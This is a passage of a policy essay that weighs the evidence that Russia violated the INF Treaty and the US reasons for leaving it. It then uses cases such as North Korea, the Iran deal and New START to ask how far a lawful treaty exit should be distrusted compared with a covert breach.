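Until late 2018, the United States published its conclusions about Russia's compliance but no test data or images that outside experts could use to check them. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told The Moscow Times (2017) that he was fairly confident Russia had not committed "a blatant, deliberate violation". He thought Russia might have interpreted the treaty differently.

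SIPRI likewise doubted in June 2018 that the violation was as clear-cut as US reports suggested. Sea-launched missiles and the Iskander launcher were each lawful, and the problem seemed to arise from combining them. The treaty's exception for tests on land added to the uncertainty. SIPRI also cited Mikhail Barabanov, an expert on the Russian military, who suggested that the dispute might be about the missile's larger fuel tank rather than any long flight. Gottemoeller had already rejected this idea in 2015, saying that Russia had flight-tested the missile to banned ranges.

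Press reports placed the tests at Kapustin Yar in western Russia. SIPRI argued that anything but a short-range test from there would have to end in Kazakhstan, and it knew of no public record of such a flight. But a cruise missile can turn in flight and cover a long distance without landing far away, which weakens this objection.

Coats partly answered SIPRI's doubt by explaining how Russia could have used the exception as cover, but his statement was still an assertion by one party to the dispute. In *US–Russian nuclear arms control and disarmament*, a review of the events of 2018, SIPRI researchers Topychkanov, Kile and Davis still found the allegations difficult to evaluate because inspections had ended in 2001 and there were no verified technical details about the missile.

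The allies provided the best outside support for the US case at the time. In July 2018 NATO leaders called a violation only "the most plausible assessment". By December the alliance's foreign ministers had "concluded" that the missile violated the treaty, according to the *NATO Foreign Ministers' statement* published by the UK government. The Netherlands said that it had independently confirmed the violation. Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, also said that Russia's missile violated the treaty and that Russia should destroy it.

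European governments wanted to keep the treaty, and several objected when Trump announced he would leave it. They had little reason to exaggerate the Russian violation, although they had reason to avoid a public split with Washington. In early 2019, a reader without access to secret intelligence could reasonably have thought the violation very likely but not proven.

### Russia's countercharges

Russia made three accusations of its own. The most serious concerned the Mk 41, a launcher that the US Navy uses for many kinds of missile, including the Tomahawk cruise missile. The United States had installed a version of it on land at Aegis Ashore, a missile defence site in Romania that became operational in 2016, and was planning another site in Poland. Russia argued that the treaty banned these launchers if they could fire Tomahawks.

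The United States replied that the land version shared some structural parts with the naval one but lacked the software, fire control hardware and other equipment needed to fire cruise missiles. It also argued that the treaty banned launchers of ground-launched cruise missiles, and that nobody had ever fired a Tomahawk from one of these launchers on land. The Congressional Research Service thought the treaty's wording favoured the United States, but called the definitions "somewhat circular". Under those definitions, a sea-launched missile becomes a ground-launched one if someone fires it from the ground.

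Russia had some reason to worry, because an outsider cannot see what software a launcher contains. Earlier arms control agreements had dealt with this problem by requiring visible differences between similar systems with different purposes. The INF Treaty did not require such differences for these launchers, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that the United States might do more to reassure Moscow.

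Another accusation concerned the target missiles that the United States fires to test its missile defences. One of them, the Hera, used motors from retired long-range missiles and flew about 1,000 kilometres. The American answer is strong, because the treaty explicitly allowed older booster stages for research under certain conditions, and the targets had never carried warheads.

Russia also claimed that armed drones were banned cruise missiles. The treaty defines a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays aloft by aerodynamic lift, which describes a drone fairly well. US officials answered that drones are not missiles, because they return to base and fly again. The definition does not require a one-way flight, so the Russian reading is possible. But it would make the treaty ban a kind of aircraft, which seems too broad for an agreement about missiles.

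These accusations mostly concerned equipment that the United States acknowledged having, so the two governments could argue about what the treaty meant and, in one case, how the Mk 41 launcher worked. But the United States first had to persuade Russia to admit that the 9M729 missile existed. Even if Russia was right about the launchers, its own missile would still have violated the treaty.

### The American withdrawal

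For several years the United States tried to keep the treaty in force. Obama administration officials said it still served American and allied interests. In December 2017 the Trump administration announced a strategy of more diplomacy, economic measures against companies involved in making the missile, and research on an American missile of the same range. The treaty allowed such research but not production or flight-testing. The administration promised to stop the research and lift the economic measures if Russia complied.

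Congress wanted a firmer response, so it ordered the Pentagon to set up a programme for a mobile missile with a range the treaty banned. In 2018 it declared that Russia's conduct entitled the United States to suspend the treaty.

On 20 October 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. The announcement seemed to surprise the NATO allies, who, according to Topychkanov and colleagues, persuaded Washington to give Russia more time. On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. He said that the United States would not test, produce or deploy any banned system during that period.

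Russia did not destroy the missile. On 1 February 2019, NATO's *Statement on Russia's failure to comply with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (2019) repeated the allies' support for the US finding. The next day the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in response.

The suspension was lawful only if Russia was in material breach, but the withdrawal would probably have stood even if the United States had been wrong about the 9M729. The Russian missile also fitted the withdrawal clause better than the terrorism Bush had cited in 2001, because it was the kind of weapon the treaty banned.

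On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the US military fired a ground-launched cruise missile from San Nicolas Island, off California. The Pentagon said the missile flew more than 500 kilometres, which the treaty would have prohibited. Preparations must have begun well before August, but this does not prove a violation, because the treaty allowed research and the United States had suspended its obligations in February.

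The test also affected the argument about Aegis Ashore. The Pentagon confirmed that it had used an Mk 41 launcher but said the system differed from the one in Romania. The test therefore showed that a launcher of this type could fire a cruise missile from land if equipped to do so, but it did not show that the Romanian site had the necessary equipment.

### Was China the real reason?

China never joined the INF Treaty, and most of its missiles have ranges that the treaty banned for the United States and Russia. When Trump announced the withdrawal, he cited both Russia's violation and China's absence from the treaty. This led to a dispute over whether Russia's conduct was the reason for leaving or mainly an excuse.

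Some evidence suggests that China was one reason for the US withdrawal. In early 2017 Jim Mattis, the US defence secretary, said that Russia's violation would not give it a significant military advantage, which makes it harder to explain the withdrawal by the 9M729 alone. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, reports that the US Army took its new Typhon launcher, which can fire Tomahawks from land, to the Pacific, deploying it in the Philippines in 2024 and Australia in 2025. The United States also made its first foreign deployment of a new hypersonic weapon in Australia. However, it has agreed to station both systems in Germany as well.

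Other evidence suggests that the violation mattered in its own right. The United States had stayed in the treaty for decades while China built up its missiles, and two administrations spent years asking Russia to comply. Pompeo's deadline also gave Russia a chance to test whether the violation was the real reason for leaving. If Russia had destroyed the 9M729 in January 2019, the United States would have lost its stated reason and would have had to stay or admit that it wanted to leave because of China.

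Russia's violation and concern about China probably both contributed to the US withdrawal. The violation made it much easier to justify withdrawing to allies and Congress, while China gave the US military a use for the missiles it would be free to build. Topychkanov and colleagues thought that Washington and Moscow both seemed inclined to let the treaty collapse, partly because of shared concern about China. The withdrawal would have been lawful for either reason, because China's missiles also related to the treaty's subject matter. The evidence does not establish whether the United States would have left over China alone.

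### Russia's moratorium

After the American exit, Putin announced that Russia would not deploy missiles of the formerly banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. He invited the United States to do the same. Washington and its allies rejected the offer almost immediately because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. According to a 2019 press report that Liang cites, the United States had told its allies that Russia had four battalions of these missiles.

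Later offers were more specific. In October 2020 Putin proposed inspections to confirm that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, in exchange for inspections of the Aegis Ashore sites. The United States indicated in the winter of 2021–22 that it was willing to discuss limits on such missiles and some transparency measures. It broke off the talks when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

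Russia ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025. *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium*, a report by the state news agency TASS, quoted a Foreign Ministry statement that the conditions for keeping it had vanished. The ministry cited the Typhon deployments in the Philippines and Australia, among other things. Ryabkov had warned in April that American deployments in Europe and Asia would end the moratorium.

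It is less clear whether Russia had kept its promise. In posts that appeared in The War Zone's *Russia’s Treaty-Busting Screwdriver Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine* (2025), Podvig noted that Russia reportedly began firing the 9M729 at Ukraine on 21 August 2025, less than three weeks after ending the moratorium, and took this as a sign that the moratorium had been real. But Ukraine recorded two 9M729 launches in 2022, and in November 2024 Russia fired the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, at Ukraine. The moratorium covered deployment rather than use, and there were no inspections, so Russia could have kept to its wording while fielding missiles at home.

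### The missile in Ukraine

*Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (Reuters, 2025) reports the first confirmation that Russia had used the 9M729 in combat, which came from Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha. Another senior Ukrainian official said Russia had launched the missile 23 times between August and October 2025. A military source said one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres on 5 October, the day an attack hit a house in Lapaiivka, a village near Lviv in western Ukraine. Ukraine's General Prosecutor's Office later gave the same distance for a missile that struck a home near Lviv and killed five civilians, according to UNITED24 Media.

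These claims come from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia and was asking Washington for Tomahawks at the time. But there is also physical evidence. Reuters reviewed photographs of debris from Lapaiivka showing two fragments marked 9M729. Jeffrey Lewis, an American missile expert, found the engine and other parts consistent with what he expected of the missile. In February, Reuters (2026) published images of other fragments, which two experts said strongly indicated the 9M729. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) treats the images as confirmation that Russia has used the missile.

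Russia has said little. When journalists asked about the October report, the Kremlin's spokesman referred them to the defence ministry, which did not immediately answer Reuters, according to Dawn's *Kremlin refers questions to defence ministry on Russian missile strikes on Ukraine* (2025).

Lapaiivka is more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory. If Russia fired the missile from its own soil, the missile must have flown farther than the 480 kilometres Russia had given as its maximum range, even if the Ukrainian figure of 1,200 is too high.

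In The Insider, the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann estimated the missile's maximum range at about 1,728 kilometres. He calculated that 407 kilograms of fuel would keep it in the air for about 2.16 hours, which implies an average speed of 800 kilometres an hour. He argued that, with a realistic engine, the range could fall below 500 kilometres only if the fuel tank were absurdly small for the missile's size.

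Many accounts give a longer range of 2,500 kilometres, which deserves more caution. CSIS took that figure from a 2017 US Air Force intelligence report, which gave it for a ground-launched version of the Kalibr, a Russian naval missile. Kristensen's *NASIC Removes Russian INF-Violating Missile From Report* recounts that the Air Force then quietly published a corrected report that no longer listed a ground-launched version.

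The strikes did not violate the INF Treaty, which had ended six years earlier. They also cannot prove what Russia tested before 2015, and Russia was free to give the missile a longer range after August 2019. But a large redesign seems unlikely, since Hoffmann's estimate suggests that a missile of this size would have had the range from the start. If so, Russia broke the treaty simply by producing the 9M729, however far it flew in tests, because Article VII defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly.

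## When does a lawful exit deserve as much distrust as a breach?

In the INF dispute, the United States withdrew from the treaty and Russia very probably violated it, yet many theorists of cooperation would call both "defection". Helfer traces this habit to the Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Players cannot leave the game, so scholars who model treaties with it have to treat withdrawal as either cooperation or defection, and some treat it as cheating. John Setear, whom Helfer cites, equates even a failure to sign or ratify with defecting.

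Helfer thinks that giving lawful exit and breach the same label hides a difference that matters to other governments. Governments use a state's reputation to predict how it will treat its next promise, and if that reputation is bad, they may refuse to deal with the state or demand extra assurances. A state that announces its withdrawal and waits out the notice period is following the treaty's rules, when it could often have cheated instead. Helfer infers that it may well follow the rules of later treaties too, so its reputation for obeying the law may suffer very little.

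He adds that the remaining parties have a selfish reason to treat a departing state leniently, because they may want to use the exit clause themselves one day. An exit clause can also prevent violations, since a government that no longer accepts a treaty might otherwise stay in it and break it habitually.

Helfer conjectures, more specifically, that a rare exit harms a state's reputation about as much as declining to ratify the treaty would have. This is convincing if the question is whether the state obeys the law, but less convincing for partners who have relied on its membership. A country that joins a disarmament treaty and later leaves may have given others a reason to scrap weapons, which a country that never joins does not do.

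An experiment that Helfer describes is also some evidence against the charitable view. Researchers let players in a Prisoners' Dilemma leave the game for a fixed payment. They expected cooperators to take the offer, since cooperators earned less by staying, but defectors left more often. The researchers thought a sense of duty to the group had kept the cooperators in. If governments behaved the same way, cheats would be over-represented among those that leave treaties. But the players were individuals deciding for themselves, and none had to defend the choice in public, as a government might.

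### Exits that cost as much as violations

According to Helfer, a state that lawfully leaves one treaty after another, or keeps refusing to ratify them, shows that it tends to avoid cooperation. He thinks this harms the state about as much as a record of violations, especially if it helped to write the treaties. His example in 2005 was the United States, which had stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the International Criminal Court and the landmine ban, among others. Most of the items on his list were refusals to join rather than exits.

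The United States has since also withdrawn from the UN's framework treaty on climate change. Discussing this withdrawal, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that presidents who can leave and rejoin major agreements at will create "profound instability in U.S. foreign relations".

An exit can also do more harm than a breach because it normally ends every obligation in the treaty, while a violation may concern a single article. Helfer therefore allows that leaving a prominent treaty or organisation may damage a state's reputation more than breaking one commitment would.

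Helfer's most important exception is opportunistic exit, a withdrawal timed to keep the benefits of others' compliance while escaping one's own obligations. This can happen when the parties perform at different times, and one leaves after its partners have delivered but before it has done its own part. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), for example, a member can build a civil nuclear programme, partly with foreign help, then leave on three months' notice and use the facilities for weapons. Helfer thinks choosing exit over breach does little to protect a state's reputation in such a case.

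Treaty drafters can reduce this risk. Many investment treaties forbid withdrawal for the first ten years and continue to protect existing investments after a state leaves. Under the 2004 U.S. model treaty, that protection lasts ten more years.

A state may also threaten to leave in order to get better terms. Helfer thinks the damage to its reputation depends on how its partners see the threat. If they think the state is trying to reopen a settled bargain and take a larger share, the threat will hurt its reputation about as much as a violation would. If they think it is responding to events that nobody foresaw and that hit it especially hard, they will be more forgiving.

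Governments prefer to describe their exits in the second way, so it helps if others can check the explanation. When the United States left the protocol on consular disputes in 2005, a State Department official said that the International Court of Justice had interpreted the underlying convention in an unexpected way. He promised that the United States would still carry out the court's existing judgments, and noted that 70 percent of the convention's parties had never joined the protocol. Other governments could check that figure and see whether the United States carried out the judgments. The explanation did not make up for the lack of notice, but it was better than only citing national interest.

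### Does an exit clause put a price on leaving?

A state that uses an exit clause does something that every party agreed to allow, so it may seem odd to hold the exit against it. In a related argument about breaches, Brewster (2013) argues in *Pricing Compliance* that formal penalties can replace the reputational damage from breaking a treaty. Most international lawyers assume that the penalties add to that damage.

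She relies on the legal scholar Robert Cooter's distinction between sanctions and prices. A sanction is meant to stop the conduct, and it grows if the offender persists or acts deliberately. A price only reflects the harm done, and whoever pays it has in effect bought permission.

Brewster illustrates this with a study of ten daycare centres in Israel by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. At first, each centre had about ten late collections a week. Six centres then introduced a fine, and their late collections rose to about twenty a week each, while the other four saw no significant change. When the six centres dropped the fine, lateness stayed at the higher level. Brewster attributes this to some parents no longer feeling guilty once they could pay for the extra time.

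She sees a similar pattern in the World Trade Organization. A member that breaks a trade rule can still seem cooperative if it accepts the ruling against it and tolerates the retaliation that the organisation authorises. Its reputation suffers more if it rejects the ruling.

Brewster considers whether exit clauses work in the same way but does not settle the matter. Other governments might regard a lawful exit as part of the bargain and think no worse of the state that leaves, or they might regard it as permitted but unhelpful and think less of that state. She suggests that people are more likely to take the first view when the consequences of using a clause are fixed in advance. A six-month notice period fits that description, because it is the same whatever the state's motives and however much harm its exit does. On this view, the United States had done everything it owed for leaving the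 ABM Treaty once its notice period ended in June 2002.

Applying this to arms control raises two problems. The first is that notice gives the partner time rather than compensation, and that time is enough only if it covers the partner's response time, meaning how long the partner needs to restore its position. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, cites Barbara Koremenos's finding that treaties with enforcement problems are more likely to have long notice periods. The six months' notice that Russia got in 2001–02 was much shorter than its response time.

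A supreme-interests clause attaches a condition to withdrawal. A state leaving the ABM Treaty had to name extraordinary events, while the Moscow Treaty required no reason and so came much closer to letting a state leave at will. A state that leaves under a supreme-interests clause with poor reasons has followed the procedure but not the spirit of the bargain, and its partners can fairly hold that against it.

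Brewster also gives a practical reason not to punish lawful exits too harshly. If a state expects to lose its reputation whether it uses a treaty's escape options or violates the treaty, violation becomes relatively more attractive. Because this argument is about incentives rather than evidence, governments might be wise to treat open leavers more gently than cheats even if the two were equally likely to let them down again.

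*Exit from Trade Agreements* (Brewster 2018) distinguishes a reputation for being uncooperative from one for being unfair, and argues that different types of exit affect each differently. The distinction is useful for arms control. A state that leaves because it no longer wants the bargain is uncooperative, but one that waits to leave until its partner has disarmed is also unfair.

### Principled and pragmatic exits

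How much distrust a lawful exit deserves also depends on the state's motive. Bang-Jensen's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, identified more than 4,800 withdrawals from treaties in the UN's archive. In a principled exit, a state leaves because it rejects the treaty's norms, whether or not anyone would enforce them. In a pragmatic exit, it leaves to avoid consequences for a current or future violation.

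Bang-Jensen's example of a principled exit is states leaving early twentieth-century labour conventions that restricted women's work in the name of protecting women. States with strong rights for women and workers were more likely to leave. The example of a pragmatic exit is Burundi, which left the International Criminal Court after a conflict with the court.

A pragmatic exit seems closer to a breach than a principled one, but the distinction is hard to apply to weapons treaties because almost every state that leaves one wants to do something it forbids. The United States rejected the premise of the ABM Treaty, which sounds principled, but it also wanted to build defences that would have violated the treaty, which sounds pragmatic. A more useful question is whether the forbidden conduct began before or after the exit.

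The dissertation also complicates Helfer's warning about repeated exits. The states that left treaties most often, even as a share of the treaties they had joined, were often among those most invested in global cooperation, such as Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Both can be right if many of these exits were routine. Helfer himself sets aside exits that a state makes to join an updated treaty. A raw count of exits is therefore weak evidence of a state's reliability, and an observer should count only those that removed a commitment other parties still wanted.

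### Five questions to ask about an exit

These arguments suggest five questions.

- Was the partner complying? A state that leaves because the other side cheated is refusing to be exploited. One that leaves a partner who kept the bargain has given that partner a reason to hesitate next time.
- Did the state itself comply until its exit took effect? If not, the exit may be an attempt to escape the consequences of a violation.
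- Had it prepared to profit from leaving? Some preparation is normal and lawful. The warning signs are a hidden head start, or a departure just after the partner has done something that is hard to undo.
- Could others check its reasons? They should be able to confirm that the events happened, that they concern the treaty's subject, and that they were new.
- How often does it leave agreements that its partners want to keep?

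The questions differ in weight, so the answers do not add up to a score. Secret violation before the exit should outweigh everything else, since it removes the main reason to trust a state that leaves openly. The table applies the questions to five cases where the line between exit and breach is unclear, and to the two American exits.

| Case | Partners complying? | Complied to the end? | Prepared to profit? | Reasons checkable? | Frequent leaver? |
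|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, NPT, 2003 | Largely | No | Yes | Barely | Yes |
| Japan, Washington Naval Treaty, 1934 | Largely | On battleships, but not on cruisers | Yes, partly in secret | Demand was open, plans were not | Had just left the League of Nations |
| United States, Iran nuclear deal, 2018 | Yes | Until the announcement | Left after Iran had performed | Yes, but mostly not new | Yes |
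| Russia, New START, 2023 (suspension) | Disputed | No | Kept the limits on US forces | In part | Yes |
| Five European states, landmine ban, 2025 | Yes, but Russia is not a member | Yes, as far as is known | No | Yes | Mostly no |
| United States, ABM Treaty, 2002 | Yes | Yes | Slightly, in the open | In part | Somewhat |
| United States, INF Treaty, 2019 | No | Yes, until it suspended the treaty | Slightly | Weakly then, better now | Yes |

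### North Korea: violation first, exit second

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and agreed to fuller inspections in 1992, according to the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung's *DPRK Announces NPT Withdrawal*. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then found discrepancies in its declaration. They asked to take samples at two waste sites, and North Korea refused. In early 1993 the agency invoked its power to carry out special inspections for the first time (International Peace Institute, 2010). North Korea refused again and in March gave three months' notice that it would leave the treaty.

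North Korea suspended its withdrawal notice just before it took effect. But according to the IAEA, its board concluded in June 1994 that North Korea was "continuing to widen its non-compliance", and North Korea left the agency three days later. Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* describes how North Korea completed its exit from the NPT in January 2003, after US officials had confronted it with evidence of secret work on enriching uranium. Both times it invoked the NPT's exit clause, others had already found evidence of cheating.

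North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty may not have been valid. North Korea said in 2003 that it would take effect the next day, because it had already used up almost all of the notice period in 1993. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese peace initiative, points out that if the withdrawal was invalid, or if North Korea acquired nuclear weapons before announcing it, acquiring them broke the treaty. The US State Department maintains that North Korea was in violation when it announced its withdrawal.

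The NPT's withdrawal clause offers some protection against this kind of exit. Bunn and Timerbaev, who helped to negotiate the treaty for the United States and the Soviet Union, note that a departing state must send its reasons to the UN Security Council and the other parties. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, argued in an interview that Helfer quotes that leaving "does not get them off the hook of the Security Council". The Council imposed sanctions on North Korea but did not stop its nuclear programme. North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests since it left, and in May 2026 its UN envoy repeated that the treaty did not bind it, according to CP24's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026).

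Peh and Park argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that the treaty's monitoring exposed North Korea's violations and gave a global response legitimacy, even though it could not prevent the withdrawal. The final notice of withdrawal also had some value as a warning, since North Korea's first nuclear test came more than three years later. But the notice is not evidence of North Korea's honesty, and an observer should treat this case as a breach.

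### Japan: long notice, hidden plans

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan came to resent its lower figure and demanded equality. On 29 December 1934 it gave the two years' notice the treaty required, and the other members knew why it was leaving and when. The treaty ended for all members on 31 December 1936.

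Japan's conduct before the exit was less open. Its navy had begun planning the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, when the treaty's limit was 35,000. Designing such a ship was lawful, and Japan did not start building it until November 1937. But Japan had built cruisers heavier than the treaty allowed and understated their weight. It had also designed some support ships for quick conversion into aircraft carriers.

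Japan's two years' notice gave the United States and Britain time to plan new battleships, but it did not reveal what Japan would build. In 1938 they and France asked Japan whether it was exceeding the old limit, and Japan refused to say. An exit can give fair warning that a limit will end without showing what the departing state will do next. Japan deserved less trust than its notice suggested, but more than if it had secretly built the *Yamato* while still bound by the treaty.

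### The Iran deal: leaving a partner that had complied

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It had no withdrawal clause, and the US government regarded it as a set of political commitments rather than a treaty. But the UN Security Council had endorsed the deal, and critics argued that the United States violated the Council's resolution by leaving.

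President Trump announced the departure on 8 May 2018. He gave companies 90 or 180 days to wind up their business in Iran before the sanctions returned. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

The order of events resembles Helfer's opportunistic exit. By January 2016 Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, taken about two-thirds of its centrifuges out of service and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. The United States could restore its sanctions with a presidential order. But Iran had received more than two years of sanctions relief, and it could rebuild much of its programme, as it began to do in 2019. The United States does not seem to have planned its exit from the start, because a different president had made the deal.

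Trump's main objections were that some limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Anyone could check these points against the text, but they had been just as true when the deal was made in 2015. He also cited Iranian documents that Israel had seized, which mostly concerned weapons work from before the deal. The most important change since 2015 was that the United States had a new president.

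This exit comes closer to a breach than the other American exits discussed here. Iran had complied, yet it lost the sanctions relief it had bargained for because a new president disliked the terms. The exit still differs from a covert violation because Iran knew on the day of the announcement that the relief was ending.

### New START: suspending a treaty without leaving it

New START, a 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, let either country withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that its supreme interests were at risk. On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty rather than withdrawing from it, and a law to that effect followed a week later. Russia stopped sharing data and kept blocking inspections, as it had since August 2022, but it promised to respect the limits on warheads and launchers.

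The treaty had no provision for suspension, so Russia needed another legal ground, such as a material breach by the United States. Russia complained that it could not confirm that the United States had properly converted some submarine launch tubes and bombers. Putin also blamed Western support for Ukraine, including alleged help with attacks on Russian bomber bases. The complaint about conversions concerned the treaty directly, and the attacks on the bases had some connection to it, but the wider quarrel over Ukraine did not. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld its own data in response.

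Russia suspended the treaty openly, so this was not a covert violation. But it gave almost no warning, and it dropped the part of the treaty that let the United States check the rest. If Russia had withdrawn, the United States would have been free of the limits after three months. Instead, the suspension left the United States bound by those limits but unable to properly verify Russia's compliance. In this respect the suspension was worse for the United States than a lawful exit, and it deserves a level of distrust closer to that of a breach.

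### The landmine ban: a threat from outside the treaty

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. The treaty required departing states to give six months' notice and "a full explanation of the reasons motivating this withdrawal". The five states could easily explain their reasons, because the war was public, recent and directly relevant to their defence.

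Finland and Poland had also each destroyed about a million mines after joining, so they left in a weaker position than when they joined. The withdrawals took little security from the other members because no mines were aimed at them. Lithuania had left the treaty on cluster munitions earlier that year, but none of the five states routinely abandons arms agreements.

The best argument against these exits is that they undermine the treaty's purpose. Mines kill civilians long after wars end, and the members had agreed never to use them under any circumstances. A ban that states leave when they feel threatened protects few people in the wars where it matters. The drafters partly foresaw this and wrote the withdrawal clause so that a state stays bound if it is at war when its notice period ends. Ukraine, which was at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty rather than withdrawing,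 although the text does not provide for suspension.

The exits therefore show that these states put their defence above the ban when the two conflict. But the exits give little reason to expect these states to cheat, or to leave an agreement that includes the country they fear.

### Scoring the ABM and INF exits

The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty looks worst when judged by the partner's conduct. Russia was complying in 2001, and Washington did not suggest otherwise. The American reasons could be only partly checked, because they concerned an old trend and a future danger.

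The United States' own conduct was much better. It kept to the limits until the exit took effect, and its preparations in Alaska, which it made openly, gave it only a small head start. The exit also freed Russia to build defences, but Russia gained less from this because the United States had more money and better technology. Russia had good reason to doubt that Washington would stay in a treaty it found inconvenient, but no new reason to suspect it of secret violations.

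The INF exit is easier to defend, because Russia was very probably cheating and had a final chance to stop. The American missile test soon after the exit shows some preparation but does not prove that the United States violated the treaty. Outsiders could check little of the evidence in 2019, though missile debris from Ukraine has since made the stated reason for leaving more credible.

The INF exit looks like weaker evidence of US reliability when considered alongside two other exits. The United States had left the Iran deal the year before, even though Iran was complying with it. In November 2020 it also left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights over its members' territory. It justified that exit, like the INF exit, by accusing Russia of violations.

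## What should an observer infer from an exit and from a breach?

A government that leaves a treaty shows that it now values its freedom more than the treaty and is willing to say so while its partners can still prepare. A covert violation, once discovered, shows the same preference, along with a willingness to deceive and a belief that nobody would find out, or that nobody would do much about it.

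Fred Iklé, who later headed the US arms control agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a government from cheating unless it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that the consequences may be mild, because the injured country may only restore the military balance that existed before the agreement. A government that expects only this response gains if its cheating goes unnoticed and is no worse off if it is caught, or as Iklé put it, "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the injured country has to be ready to go further, by spending more on arms and risking a faster arms race.

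A breach is therefore partly evidence about how the violator sees its victim. The Soviet Union built the Krasnoyarsk radar where American satellites were likely to find it eventually, so it can't have been relying on secrecy alone. It may have expected Washington to complain but do little.

How much an observer learns from either act also depends on what the observer expected. *Reputation and International Law* (Guzman 2005) sets this out in a simple model. A state that keeps a promise gives up whatever it could have gained by breaking it. Other states expect a state with a good reputation to comply as long as this forgone gain is below some level, X, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a lower level, Y. They revise their opinion of a state when its behavior surprises them.

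Suppose X is 10 and Y is 4. If compliance costs 2, everyone expects both states to comply, and nobody learns anything when they do. Guzman's example is a treaty in which Iceland and Lesotho promise not to invade each other. If compliance costs 15, everyone expects both states to violate the treaty, so a violation is equally uninformative. For example, a country in a civil war might violate an environmental treaty because its officials can't safely reach parts of its territory. A state's choice helps others judge which kind of state it is only when compliance costs between 4 and 10.

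In Guzman's account, states can only comply or defect, but the same reasoning applies to exits. By December 2001 Bush had spent months saying that he wanted defences the ABM Treaty banned, so Moscow learned little from his notice of withdrawal. Russia's missile was more of a surprise, because Moscow said it wanted to keep the INF Treaty.

In the model, observers know what a state stands to gain by defecting, but with weapons programmes they often don't. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that governments often misread each other's motives and so fail to cooperate even when their aims are compatible. It recommends considering the other side's interest in keeping an agreement as well as its reputation.

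### Violations that nobody finds

A state has to announce a lawful exit, so observers see every one, but some violations go undetected. A comparison of the two records is therefore biased.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state is secretly breaking a treaty, and that inspectors and intelligence services catch 30 percent of such violations. Out of 100 such states, 20 would be cheating, and six of those would be caught. That would leave 94 states with clean records, 14 of them cheating. The chance that a state with a clean record is cheating is therefore about 15 percent, only five percentage points below the observer's original estimate.

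The result depends heavily on the detection rate. If others catch 60 percent of violations, a clean record lowers the chance of cheating to 9 percent. A detection rate of 90 percent lowers it to about 2 percent, and a rate of 10 percent only to 18 percent. The same clean record can therefore be much stronger evidence of compliance in a country where secrets leak than in one where they don't. A short record is weaker evidence, and two years without a detected violation show very little if violations usually take five years to come to light.

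The same problem distorts simple counts. If a historian finds ten exits and three covert violations among a group of states, but observers detect only 30 percent of violations, the three known cases suggest about ten in all. These states would then have cheated about as often as they left, even though known exits outnumber known violations by more than three to one.

The calculation so far assumes no false accusations. If others wrongly accuse 5 percent of the 80 honest states, there will be four false accusations alongside the six true ones, and only 60 percent of accusations will be correct. Roberts reported that many friends and allies of the United States thought it unreliable at confirming violations and sharing the evidence. The Reagan administration, for example, had failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan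 and Southeast Asia. Roberts also noted that allies may find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it.

Under some conditions, staying in a treaty without a detected breach is a worse sign than leaving it. Suppose a treaty has become very inconvenient for a state, and an observer thinks the state is equally likely to be scrupulous or deceitful. In this invented example, a scrupulous state leaves half the time and complies half the time. A deceitful one leaves 10 percent of the time, complies 30 percent and cheats 60 percent. Others catch 30 percent of the cheating.

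If the state leaves, the chance that it is scrupulous rises from 50 to 83 percent. If it stays and nobody finds a violation, the chance falls to 41 percent, because the states in this group include all the undetected cheats. Once others can catch more than two-thirds of violations, staying without being caught counts slightly in the state's favour. Good verification therefore also helps honest members, who can't easily show that they are honest without it.

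### How long each act leaves a partner exposed

A partner also needs to know how much harm each act would do. One rough measure is how many months pass after the other side stops complying before the partner restores its position. The model below is only illustrative.

- After an exit, exposure equals the response time minus the notice period, and is never less than zero.
- After a covert breach, exposure equals the detection lag plus the response time.

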